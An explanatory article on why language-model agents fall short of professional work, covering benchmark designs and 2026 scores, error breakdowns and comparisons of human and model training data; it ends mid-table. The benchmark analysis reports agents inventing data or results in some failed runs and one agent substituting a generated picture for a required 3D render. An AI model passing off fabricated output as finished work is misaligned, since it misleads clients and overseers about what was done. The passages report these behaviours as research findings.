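# Professional-level expertise in language-model agents: data-hungry learning, brittleness on unfamiliar tasks and errors over many steps

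## What would it mean for an agent to have professional expertise?

A language model is a program that predicts how text continues. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, taking an action through a tool (such as opening a file, running a calculation or sending a message), receiving the result, and then acting again. The models inside today's agents have processed more accounting manuals, case law and medical literature than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet agents often hand over work that a paying client would send back. Three common explanations are that agents need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, that they get worse when a task differs from their training data, and that they go wrong over many dependent steps. To judge these explanations, we need to know how developers make an agent and what "expert" would mean.

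### How developers make an agent

The first stage is pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A network that predicts well how a page of an auditing manual continues has learned a good deal about auditing. Most of a model's recorded knowledge comes from this stage.

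Developers then train the model on tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks the result of each complete attempt (called a rollout), and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. This method is easier to apply to work with a checkable answer, such as code that must pass a set of tests, than to work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

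The harness is the software around the trained model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages memory. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also count retry and recovery logic as part of the harness. A bare harness only sends the model the text so far, runs any tool call the model returns, adds the result to the text and repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

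Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so an agent that works on a company's accounts all December has the same weights on the 31st as on the 1st. It can still adapt to material in its current input, which is called in-context learning, and the harness can save notes and add them to the model's input later. Continual learning would go further than this, because the agent would make lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier skills.

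### Four meanings of "expert"

Suppose a junior accountant at a small law firm is about to do her first year-end close. Indiana University, in a guide for its finance staff, defines closing as finalising an organisation's financial information and producing reports after an accounting period has ended. She has to record costs the firm has incurred but not yet entered (accruals), check each account against the records behind it (reconciliation), and explain why figures differ from the budget or from last year (variance analysis). One of her accounts holds client cost advances, which are recorded as assets, not expenses, because the firm spends this money on a client's case and expects to get it back.

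One sense of professional expertise is *knowing the field*. An accountant's exams test this knowledge, and models passed them some time ago. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams when its prompt included ten worked examples. The paper itself describes a test of agents on bookkeeping and month-end work, which the data company Mercor built with the finance-software company Ramp.

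*Doing one well-specified task* is a different matter. Suppose her manager asks her to reconcile the December cost advances to the general ledger and flag anything in the wrong place. Benchek and colleagues set agents almost exactly this task in their public example. The advances ledger and the matching account agree because both show zero. But $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers on one case is recorded under expenses, and an addendum elsewhere in the files authorises treating it as an advance. An agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 made 41 tool calls, confirmed that the two balances matched and found a $2,950 labelling error, but missed the $23,500. It had retrieved the lawyers' bills but had not opened the addendum.

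*Delivering a whole project to a client's standard* means finishing the entire close, a long series of such tasks that feed into one another, and leaving files that the manager, the auditor and next year's accountant can use. Correct totals are only part of this. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench-2.0*, had agents build financial workbooks from scratch and graded each one on 105 to 126 criteria. One criterion is the accuracy of the final calculations. Another is that a single labelled date cell drives every period in the model, so that a colleague can move the whole timeline by changing one entry. They cite Barclays' purchase of Lehman Brothers assets in 2008, when an unclear spreadsheet led the bank to buy 179 items it had not meant to buy. Meeting a client's standard also means finding out what the client wants. Benchek and colleagues excluded tasks that need a person in the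 loop, and they concede that this leaves out a judgment staff accountants make constantly, whether to ask a question or proceed on an assumption.

The remaining meaning is *getting better at a particular job over months*. Oracle's *Understanding Period-End Close Tasks*, a manual for its accounting software, describes the closing process as "unique to every company" and advises each organisation to write down its own. By her second December, the accountant should know things that are mostly not in textbooks, such as which partner sends in his bills late and which accounts went wrong last time.

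### What experience adds to knowledge

The accounting profession requires experience as well as the exam. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) lists three model routes to a licence as a certified public accountant (CPA) in the United States, all of which require one or two years of professional experience in addition to the exam. The philosopher Michael Polanyi offered an argument for such a rule when he wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He observed that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar replaces the skill of a driver. The economist David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) uses this idea to explain which work computers had and had not taken over. The argument applies less well to language models than to older software, because models can learn the rules of English usage from examples without anyone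 writing the rules down. But it still implies that the examples must exist somewhere in the data, and a good part of an accountant's judgement is barely recorded in writing.

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson defines an expert as someone who can repeatedly perform better than others on representative tasks. In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, Ericsson (2006) writes that new professionals typically work under supervision, reach an acceptable level after months, and can work independently after a longer time, often years. Most of them then stop improving. After the first two years, length of experience is only weakly related to job performance, and he cites research in which auditors' evaluations became less accurate and less consistent the longer they had practiced. He therefore does not count reputation or years served as expertise.

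On his account, deliberate practice produces further improvement. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, give four criteria for it: a qualified teacher who designs training for the individual, a goal that the trainee can hold in mind, an activity with immediate feedback, and repeated, revised attempts. They call simply doing one's job naïve practice. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in people's performance practice explains. A meta-analysis that Ericsson and Harwell criticise found that it accounted for 26% in games, 21% in music and less than 1% in the professions. They excluded the studies that failed their criteria and arrived at 29% overall, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement. That pooled figure is weak evidence about accountants, whose performance is much harder to score than a chess player's.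 There is better support for the more modest claim that having one's work corrected in the first years on the job adds something that study does not.

Reinforcement learning resembles deliberate practice in that the agent makes repeated attempts and gets feedback. But the feedback is often only a pass or fail at the end, with no teacher to diagnose what went wrong. The training also normally happens before the agent encounters the firm where it will work.

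### Three obstacles in one set of books

*Data-hungry learning* means low sample efficiency, where a learner needs a lot of data or experience to reach a given level of skill. The manager shows the accountant the contract lawyers' fees once and explains why they count as an advance, and the accountant looks for the same thing on the next case. An agent can also follow that explanation while it is in the current input, but it needs many examples or rollouts to build the habit into its weights. The obstacle therefore concerns lasting skill more than the ability to follow a written rule.

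*Brittleness* is poor performance under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Suppose that nearly all the company accounts in a model's training data record payments to outside lawyers as an ordinary expense. The addendum makes this firm an exception, an out-of-distribution case, and an agent that applies the usual pattern gets it wrong while its work still looks competent.

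*Errors over many steps* depend on step accuracy (the probability that the agent carries out one step of a longer task correctly) and on what happens after a mistake. The misplaced $23,500 lowers the year's profit, so every later figure calculated from profit is also wrong. Poeltl and colleagues include a task in which the agent must model a company's finances day by day for ten years. If the agent leaves a $100 expense out of the cash flow on one early day, the error carries through to every later day.

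These obstacles make one another worse. If the accountant can learn from a single case, she can cope with a firm whose rules differ from the textbook, because reading one addendum is enough to change how she treats the whole account. Being able to adapt also lets her recover from mistakes. When the profit figure looks too low in step forty, she works out what kind of mistake would produce it, returns to step six, where she made it, and corrects every later step it affected. An agent that can't learn from a single case has only the usual pattern to follow, which is what produced the error. Chen and colleagues find in their survey that a single reward or pass/fail check at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so long tasks also increase the amount of data needed for learning.

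An agent can recover from many slips without learning anything, because a routine check will catch them. But the bookkeeping rule that debits must equal credits does not catch an expense that should be an asset, since the books still balance. Results from a neighbouring field suggest that agents' errors are now concentrated among those such a check misses. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a test of journal entries for crypto-asset transactions, reports that the base amounts matched the reference in 97.8% of cases, taking the best of three attempts. The remaining errors were in choosing the deciding account and including every line the entry needs, which are matters of accounting judgement.

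A failed run seldom shows which obstacle caused the failure. Benchek and colleagues attribute the $23,500 miss to incomplete information gathering, followed by faulty reasoning from the zero balance. It could also be described as brittleness, a detail lost in a long task, or the kind of ordinary oversight people make. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that vary one factor at a time.

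### Why exam scores do not settle the matter

An exam removes most of the conditions under which the three obstacles would show. It supplies the relevant facts, so nobody has to discover that an addendum exists. A wrong answer to one question usually doesn't affect the next. Past papers and study guides are plentiful, so the questions are close to the training data. This matters less for human candidates, because a person who passes can usually also learn a new office's habits in a few months. A model with the same score may not have such abilities. In July 2026, none of the nine models that Benchek and colleagues tested got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts, although the selection favoured tasks on which earlier leading models had scored badly.

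A test of professional work therefore has to specify several things that an exam need not, starting with where its tasks come from. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, compares three such tests. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had been paid for, while professionals devised the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. In all three, the agent gets one fixed prompt and delivers one set of outputs. Brand and Burnham argue that high scores would therefore point to a shift towards delegating and checking work rather than to the automation of whole jobs. A single delivery also can't show whether the agent would do better at next year's financial close.

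The *materials* given to the agent matter as much. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files the task needs, whereas APEX-Agents adds duplicates and half-finished work from unrelated projects. Poeltl and colleagues give every agent a firm's house standards in writing. This is fair to the agent, but it also means the agent doesn't have to infer the local conventions, which is a large part of a newcomer's difficulty.

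A test also needs a *judge* and a scoring rule. The run that missed the $23,500 still met 11 of 24 criteria, but that score of 45.8% overstates how much of the job it did, because the experts had built the task around the error it missed. The Remote Labor Index instead has three experts decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Many tests use another language model as judge to save money. Benchek and colleagues checked their model judge against the majority vote of three experts on 1,687 criteria and found 97.1% agreement.

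A *human baseline* should specify both how good the work is and how long it takes. The reference answers in *APEX-Accounting* represent top-tier work and score 100% by construction, a level that a new junior accountant would presumably not reach either. Given Ericsson's findings on experienced professionals, testers should measure how well the human comparison group performs rather than infer it from job titles. Task durations can be used to calculate an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the agent completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. But duration figures depend on how they are collected. The Remote Labor Index's average of 29 hours per project comes from freelancers' own reports, while GDPval's figure of 7 hours comes from experts who did the tasks.

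A score depends on the model's *harness* and budget as well as on the model itself. When Benchek and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it met 11.8% of the criteria with a limit of $1 of tokens per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50. Changing the harness moved the average across eight models by only 1.2 percentage points, but it raised the score of xAI's Grok 4.5 by 7.5 points. Poeltl and colleagues, whose tasks require a finished workbook rather than the written message that *APEX-Accounting* requires, conclude that the harness appears to affect the quality of the work substantially.

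## How close do current agents come to professional work?

In February 2026, experts rated the best agent's work at least as good as a professional's on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025. That same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work on 4% of its projects. Brand and Burnham report both figures and compare these tests with Mercor's APEX-Agents, where the best score was 30%. A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, added a fourth test, Agents' Last Exam, in June 2026. All four draw on real occupations, so the spread in scores has a lot to do with how their developers chose the tasks, what the agents had to work with and how good the result had to be.

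### How the four tests work

GDPval covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, the agent plays an account manager preparing a quote at a medical-equipment manufacturer. It receives the client's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns an Excel file. At least two experts compare the agent's output with a professional's and either prefer one or call a tie. The headline figure usually counts both the agent's wins and its ties.

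Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought past work instead of commissioning new tasks. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid an average of $41 per sample. After rejecting more than half of the samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, which represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours, but a minority of very long jobs raises the average to 29 hours. One of the long jobs, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, took 60 hours.

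The tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026) come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and people who do those jobs wrote them. In one, the agent has to work out what payments to shareholders would be worth today if a company became a real estate investment trust. About 90% of the tasks end in a text response, which a language model checks against a list of required facts. The writers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham find it unclear how far this has made the tasks unrepresentative of the actual jobs.

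Agents' Last Exam mostly uses code instead of judges to score agents' work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) had specialists in 55 subfields submit projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks with a checkable result. At release, the set had 1,490 task instances, 323 of which still awaited quality control. An instance is one case of a procedure, so a manufacturing procedure with 18 different workpieces counts as 18 instances. In that procedure, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool and scores zero if the path causes a collision, however close the finished shape comes to the reference. Code alone scores 93.2% of the published procedures. For the others, which involve things like rendered scenes, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers.

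| Test | Tasks | Time a person needs | Judge | What counts as success | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, by experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours on average | At least two experts | Win or tie against a professional's output | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects | 29 hours on average | Majority of three evaluators | A client would accept the whole project | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
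| APEX-Agents | 480, by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours on average | Language model with a rubric | Pass on a single attempt | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 instances, by specialists in 55 subfields | Hours to weeks | Mostly code | Full credit | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026, on 122 tasks |

### What agents scored in 2026

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consists of outright wins on 60% of tasks and ties on 14%. The verdict on any single task is fairly noisy, since the human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a summary of criticisms by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, its internal successor to the benchmark. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2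 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the gain without GPT-6 Astra's score, so it doesn't show how the new model compares with experts.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents on the Remote Labor Index. The best, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mainly cheap ones, so Manus would have earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 that the whole set had cost, or 1.2%. By July 2026, the success rates were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its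 rate would still have been 14.6%. The Center gives no reason for the later change to 15.8%, but the change is too small to affect the comparison.

Some of this rise may come from a better setup. Agents in the first round had one hour for each project and little relevant software preinstalled, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their maximum budget as $30. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent also reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center published no scores for older models in this setup, so its share of the rise is unknown. Two results suggest that the models account for a good part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4% even though the developers had already extended the time limit and added software before testing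 it. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, although with the larger budget.

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the work. After the Center calibrated this judge on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In the accounting test by Benchek and colleagues, a model judge nearly always agreed with experts, but its task was different. Checking whether a memo contains a certain figure only takes reading, whereas checking a 3D model means opening it in the right program and inspecting its geometry, which the agents under test are also bad at.

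On APEX-Agents, the best score rose from 24.0% for Gemini 3 Flash at the benchmark's release in January 2026 to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 a month later. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness lowers the models' scores. The agent must add and remove the harness's 79 tools itself, and many of them only wrap Python tools that the model could probably use better directly.

Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam into three slightly overlapping tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that leading agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has 55 that together cover every subfield, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent earned full credit. Codex, Claude Code and Grok CLI are harnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, respectively, and ALE-Claw is a simple harness that Sun and colleagues wrote.

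| Harness and model (June 2026 paper) | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

Last-Exam consists of the tasks that proved hardest, which makes its near-zero scores less striking (2.6% is one task out of 38). Full-Spectrum is a better guide to professional work in general. The model affected the results more than the harness did. With one harness fixed, changing the model moved the overall rate by up to 16.8 percentage points, while changing the harness moved it by 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. Part of that difference may arise because the models ranged from weak to strong, while the harnesses were all competitive.

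By autumn 2026 the best rate was much higher. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, with full credit on 45.9% of 122 tasks. But the task set had changed in the meantime, and that change alone seems to be worth several points. GPT-6 Astra gets full credit on 42.6% of tasks in this version and 34.2% in the earlier set of 147 tasks, archived in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. With partial credit, the same runs score 73.1% and 59.3%. OpenAI used partial credit when it claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on this test, and Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks.

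### Why agents do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index

Even a single model shows the gap between these two tests. GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, but completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects at its medium setting. More reasoning might have helped on the projects, but hardly enough to close the gap. Missing context can't explain the difference either, because both tests give the agent all the information it needs.

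A better explanation is that the two benchmarks require different kinds of output. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and they typically end in Microsoft Office files. Remote Labor Index projects mostly end in something to look at or listen to, because the developers kept only work that evaluators could judge in a web viewer, which ruled out back-end programming. The 15.8% automation rate therefore applies to a largely visual part of freelance work, and it would probably be higher if the set contained more code. But the developers also left out tutoring, project management and other jobs that involve dealing with people, where agents might do worse.

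Visual work is hard for agents partly because it is hard to check. An agent can check a report by rereading it, but to check a bathroom design it has to operate 3D software, look at the picture, notice that something is wrong and find the cause. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to verify and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. In one task, a client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model without textures and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of the render. On Agents' Last Exam, graphical software is the designated main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents mostly wrote scripts instead.

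File formats add to the difficulty. In the harnesses that Brand and Burnham examined, agents worked on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use less capable alternatives. Agents without a graphical desktop had to make videos with Google's Veo 3, which often garbled text in the picture. Failures under these conditions reflect the limits of the tools as well as those of the model.

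A whole project also gives an agent more ways to fail. The bathroom client needed several files that agreed with one another, and the job would have failed if the renders were unusable, even with an excellent floor plan. A GDPval judge, by contrast, only has to decide which of two outputs is better. Brand and Burnham add that the published methods include little about how judges on either test came to think like a paying customer rather than react to surface polish. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index are at least told to judge as a reasonable client would.

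The average freelance project takes a person four times as long as the average GDPval task, but the Center found no evidence that agents fail these projects because the work takes people longer. When it grouped projects by how long the freelancers had needed, the agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. This pattern is rough, since even Fable 5 had only about 38 successes across all the groups. Current models finish some digital art and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center therefore declined to calculate time horizons for this test.

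APEX-Agents tasks are shorter than GDPval tasks and also end mostly in text, but the agent has to find the relevant context itself. In the law-firm accountant's reconciliation, the agent missed $23,500 because it never opened an addendum. A GDPval version of this task would attach the addendum, whereas an APEX-Agents version would leave it in a folder with duplicates and old drafts from other cases, and the agent would have to realise that it mattered. SemiAnalysis's *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) requires even more searching and reports a best score of 12% across eleven high-value fields. According to Under30CEO, the agent in the finance part has to find the facts of a mock private equity deal in about 2,000 files, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. Those tasks are also very hard in other ways, so the zeros don't isolate the effect of the search.

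A test at Epoch AI suggests that agents can make substantial progress on professional tasks even when they have to gather the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the agents had to find the background for themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. The rubric gives partial credit, so an agent could earn that score while finishing few tasks to the staff's standard.

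### What goes wrong in the failed work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written reasons from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or cut-off parts 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One video lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, and a house looked different from one view to the next. The newer agents' failures are less crude. Fable 5's engagement ring design was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone looked careless, and the Center says a client would not accept it as finished work.

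These categories describe the product but not how the agent produced it. Sun and colleagues studied the process in failed runs of one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's Codex examined the records of each run and wrote an analysis, which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then assigned to a category. Errors of approach made up 47% of the failures (30% were wrong strategies, and 17% were runs in which the agent stopped early or left out a required deliverable). Gaps in domain knowledge made up 25%, invented data or results 6%, and errors of execution, such as bugs and wrong output formats, the other 22%. The breakdown excludes runs that ran out of time.

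Sun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge. Errors from not knowing the field are certainly common, but the error breakdown supports their conclusion only weakly. They add errors of approach to errors of understanding to reach roughly three quarters of the total, yet they define an error of approach as one where the agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan. The boundary between the categories is also blurred, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose "knowledge gap" if a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would also have avoided most of the wrong strategies.

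One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell why an agent failed. The agent had nine chest X-rays, each with two competing annotations of a collapsed area of lung, and had to inspect every image and pick the better annotation. It delivered all three tables in the required format, but it examined only a few of the images in detail, settled the rest from coordinates and rules of thumb, and scored 33%. The model may have seen too few X-rays in training to read them well, it may have been able to read them but not in unfamiliar medical software, or it may have lost track of the instructions as the run went on. Any of these three obstacles could explain the score.

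Codex with GPT-5.5 solves 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Sun and colleagues ran the same agent on the 105 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that don't require a graphical desktop, and it fully passed 23.3%. The drop could reflect brittleness on unfamiliar subjects, since Terminal-Bench covers only 6 of the 55 subfields in Agents' Last Exam. It could also reflect task length, since Terminal-Bench tasks last minutes to hours and Agents' Last Exam tasks last hours to weeks, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. The agent still completed part of the work on tasks it failed. On the easiest tier of those 105 tasks, it fully passed 37.2% and had a mean score of 68.3%, so it earned about half the available credit on the rest.

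On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, with mean scores of roughly 55% to 85%, and worst in education, with less than 25%. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is partly because training includes far more tool use in fields close to programming than in specialised professions. Agriculture's high scores are a little hard to explain this way, unless its tasks are mostly data analysis. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show whether the models need many more examples from each profession to learn its skills, or already have those skills and fail to apply them in an unfamiliar setting.

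## How much more data do models need than people?

By adulthood, a person has heard and read about 200 million words, while developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) concludes from these figures that models learn far less efficiently than people. If he is right, an agent needs far more examples of a profession's work than any trainee sees, and one small law firm's records may never contain enough. Several objections would shrink the gap, mostly by changing what counts as a person's data.

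### Counting words

Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. If each word counts as one token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had about 50,000 times as much language as the 18-year-old, and one trained on 100 trillion about 500,000 times as much. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", but that would take almost 200 trillion tokens. Published training totals are lower than that. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for its Llama 4 Scout, about 75,000 and 200,000 times the person's total.

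The human total also varies a lot. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Michael Frank (2023) puts the upper limit for a literate 20-year-old at about 400 million words. His lower limit, for someone who grew up hearing little speech and doesn't read, is about 30 million. Patel also estimates that people take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all their senses by adulthood. The last row below uses 100 billion.

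| What counts as the person's data | Total by adulthood | Ratio for a model with 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for a model with 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little speech, no reading | 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Speech and reading | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Speech and a lot of reading | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| All the senses | 100 billion | 100 | 1,000 |

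Comparing how much data models and people learn from doesn't by itself show how efficiently each learns, because they end up with different abilities. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and recall the law of many countries, so some of its training data was used to learn things that no single person knows. A fairer test trains a model on as many words as a child hears and then checks what it can do.

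### Models that learn from a child's share of words

Researchers have run such a test every year since 2023 in a competition called BabyLM, whose main tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. On basic grammar, the best models come close to people. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results on BLiMP, a test made up of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, against roughly 90% for individual people.

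Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. A model with the older GPT-2 design, trained on 10 million words, scored 65% on a set of them and did little better than chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't fix this, although a five-year-old who has heard about that many handles grammar much as adults do. The models also had the advantage of repetition, since most of those in the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed went through their data 3 to 10 times.

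The small models fall furthest short at in-context learning. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), who organised the 2025 round, considered testing the entries with prompts alone, but concluded in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little data. They cite research in which the internal mechanism behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times what Patel's adult has heard and read. As Frank points out, a child who has heard little speech can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. So the gap is small for everyday grammar but very large for learning an unfamiliar task from an explanation, which is a big part of what a new employee does. Entrants are not closing it quickly. In the 100-million-word track of 2025, none of them beat the strongest baseline, which used the design that won in 2024.

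Children also get better at learning words with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say. In his statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with the child's age raised to some power. If every hour of speech were equally useful, the power would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. Frank's estimates range from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. When he trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding power stayed near 1.

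This result comes from fitting parents' reports, not from an experiment, and part of the acceleration may come from the maturing brain rather than from learning. But it is consistent with the BabyLM results. The number of examples a child needs falls steeply in the first few years, while a model trained on the same amount of language shows no sign of a similar drop.

The kind of language children hear probably explains little of the gap. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training models on speech to children instead of Wikipedia. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of the speech around individual children and found that models learned better from some children's input than from others', partly because of how the adults interacted with the child. Still, nearly all children learn to talk despite these differences in input.

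### Evolution as earlier training

People don't start from nothing, since evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold what training puts into a model. Each of the genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four letters, so it holds about 750 megabytes, less than the 3 gigabytes he allows. He estimates that the leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at one byte each. That is more than 6,000 times the size of the genome, and only part of the genome concerns the brain.

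That rules out a genome that stores anything like trained weights, but the genome could still hold short instructions that make later learning much faster. A drive to seek out new things, for example, needs little code. The LessWrong essay cites Agent57, which beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a well-known Atari set with the help of rewards for novelty. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good learning rules and reward signals. But then the objection only explains where people's efficiency comes from, and models still lack that efficiency.

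### Data from the senses

A child also sees, hears and touches things while learning to talk. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have delivered 57 times as much data as 10 trillion tokens of text contain. The LessWrong essay revises this figure with measurements from guinea-pig retinas, which imply about 10 bits per second for each nerve fibre instead of LeCun's 80, and uses a larger body of text, 40 trillion tokens. By age 12, the child's eyes would have sent about 300 terabytes to the brain. That is 4 times the storage size of the text, or 15 times its information content, so on this count the child has had more data than the model.

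However, raw bits are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay whose author rates its main proposal "unlikely", argues that most of what reaches the eyes is predictable, as when someone sits looking at a screen. Image models can represent a whole picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A count in tokens, such as Patel's, gives the model at least 100 times as much data as a person, and there is no agreed way to convert between bits and tokens.

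Evidence about people who lack a sense doesn't require the conversion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the LessWrong essay, recalls that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. Yet he thinks people born blind or deafblind are about as capable as everyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. He cites no study for this. Patel adds that deaf people who get language only through signing and reading receive far less than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. If losing nearly all sensory data does so little harm, its volume can't be the main reason people learn fast. Touch and movement could still contribute, because deafblind people have both. Byrnes also notes that leading models train on images, which a fair comparison would have to count as part of the models' data.

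Another suggestion is that children need less data because they choose what to learn, which in theory can take far fewer examples than learning from whatever comes along. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, which does not fit this idea well.

### What people know before they start

A better-supported objection is that people bring a lot of knowledge to any new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and opens a door. They told players nothing about the goal. Then they changed the game's appearance while keeping its structure, and had a new group of 120 people play each version.

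| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
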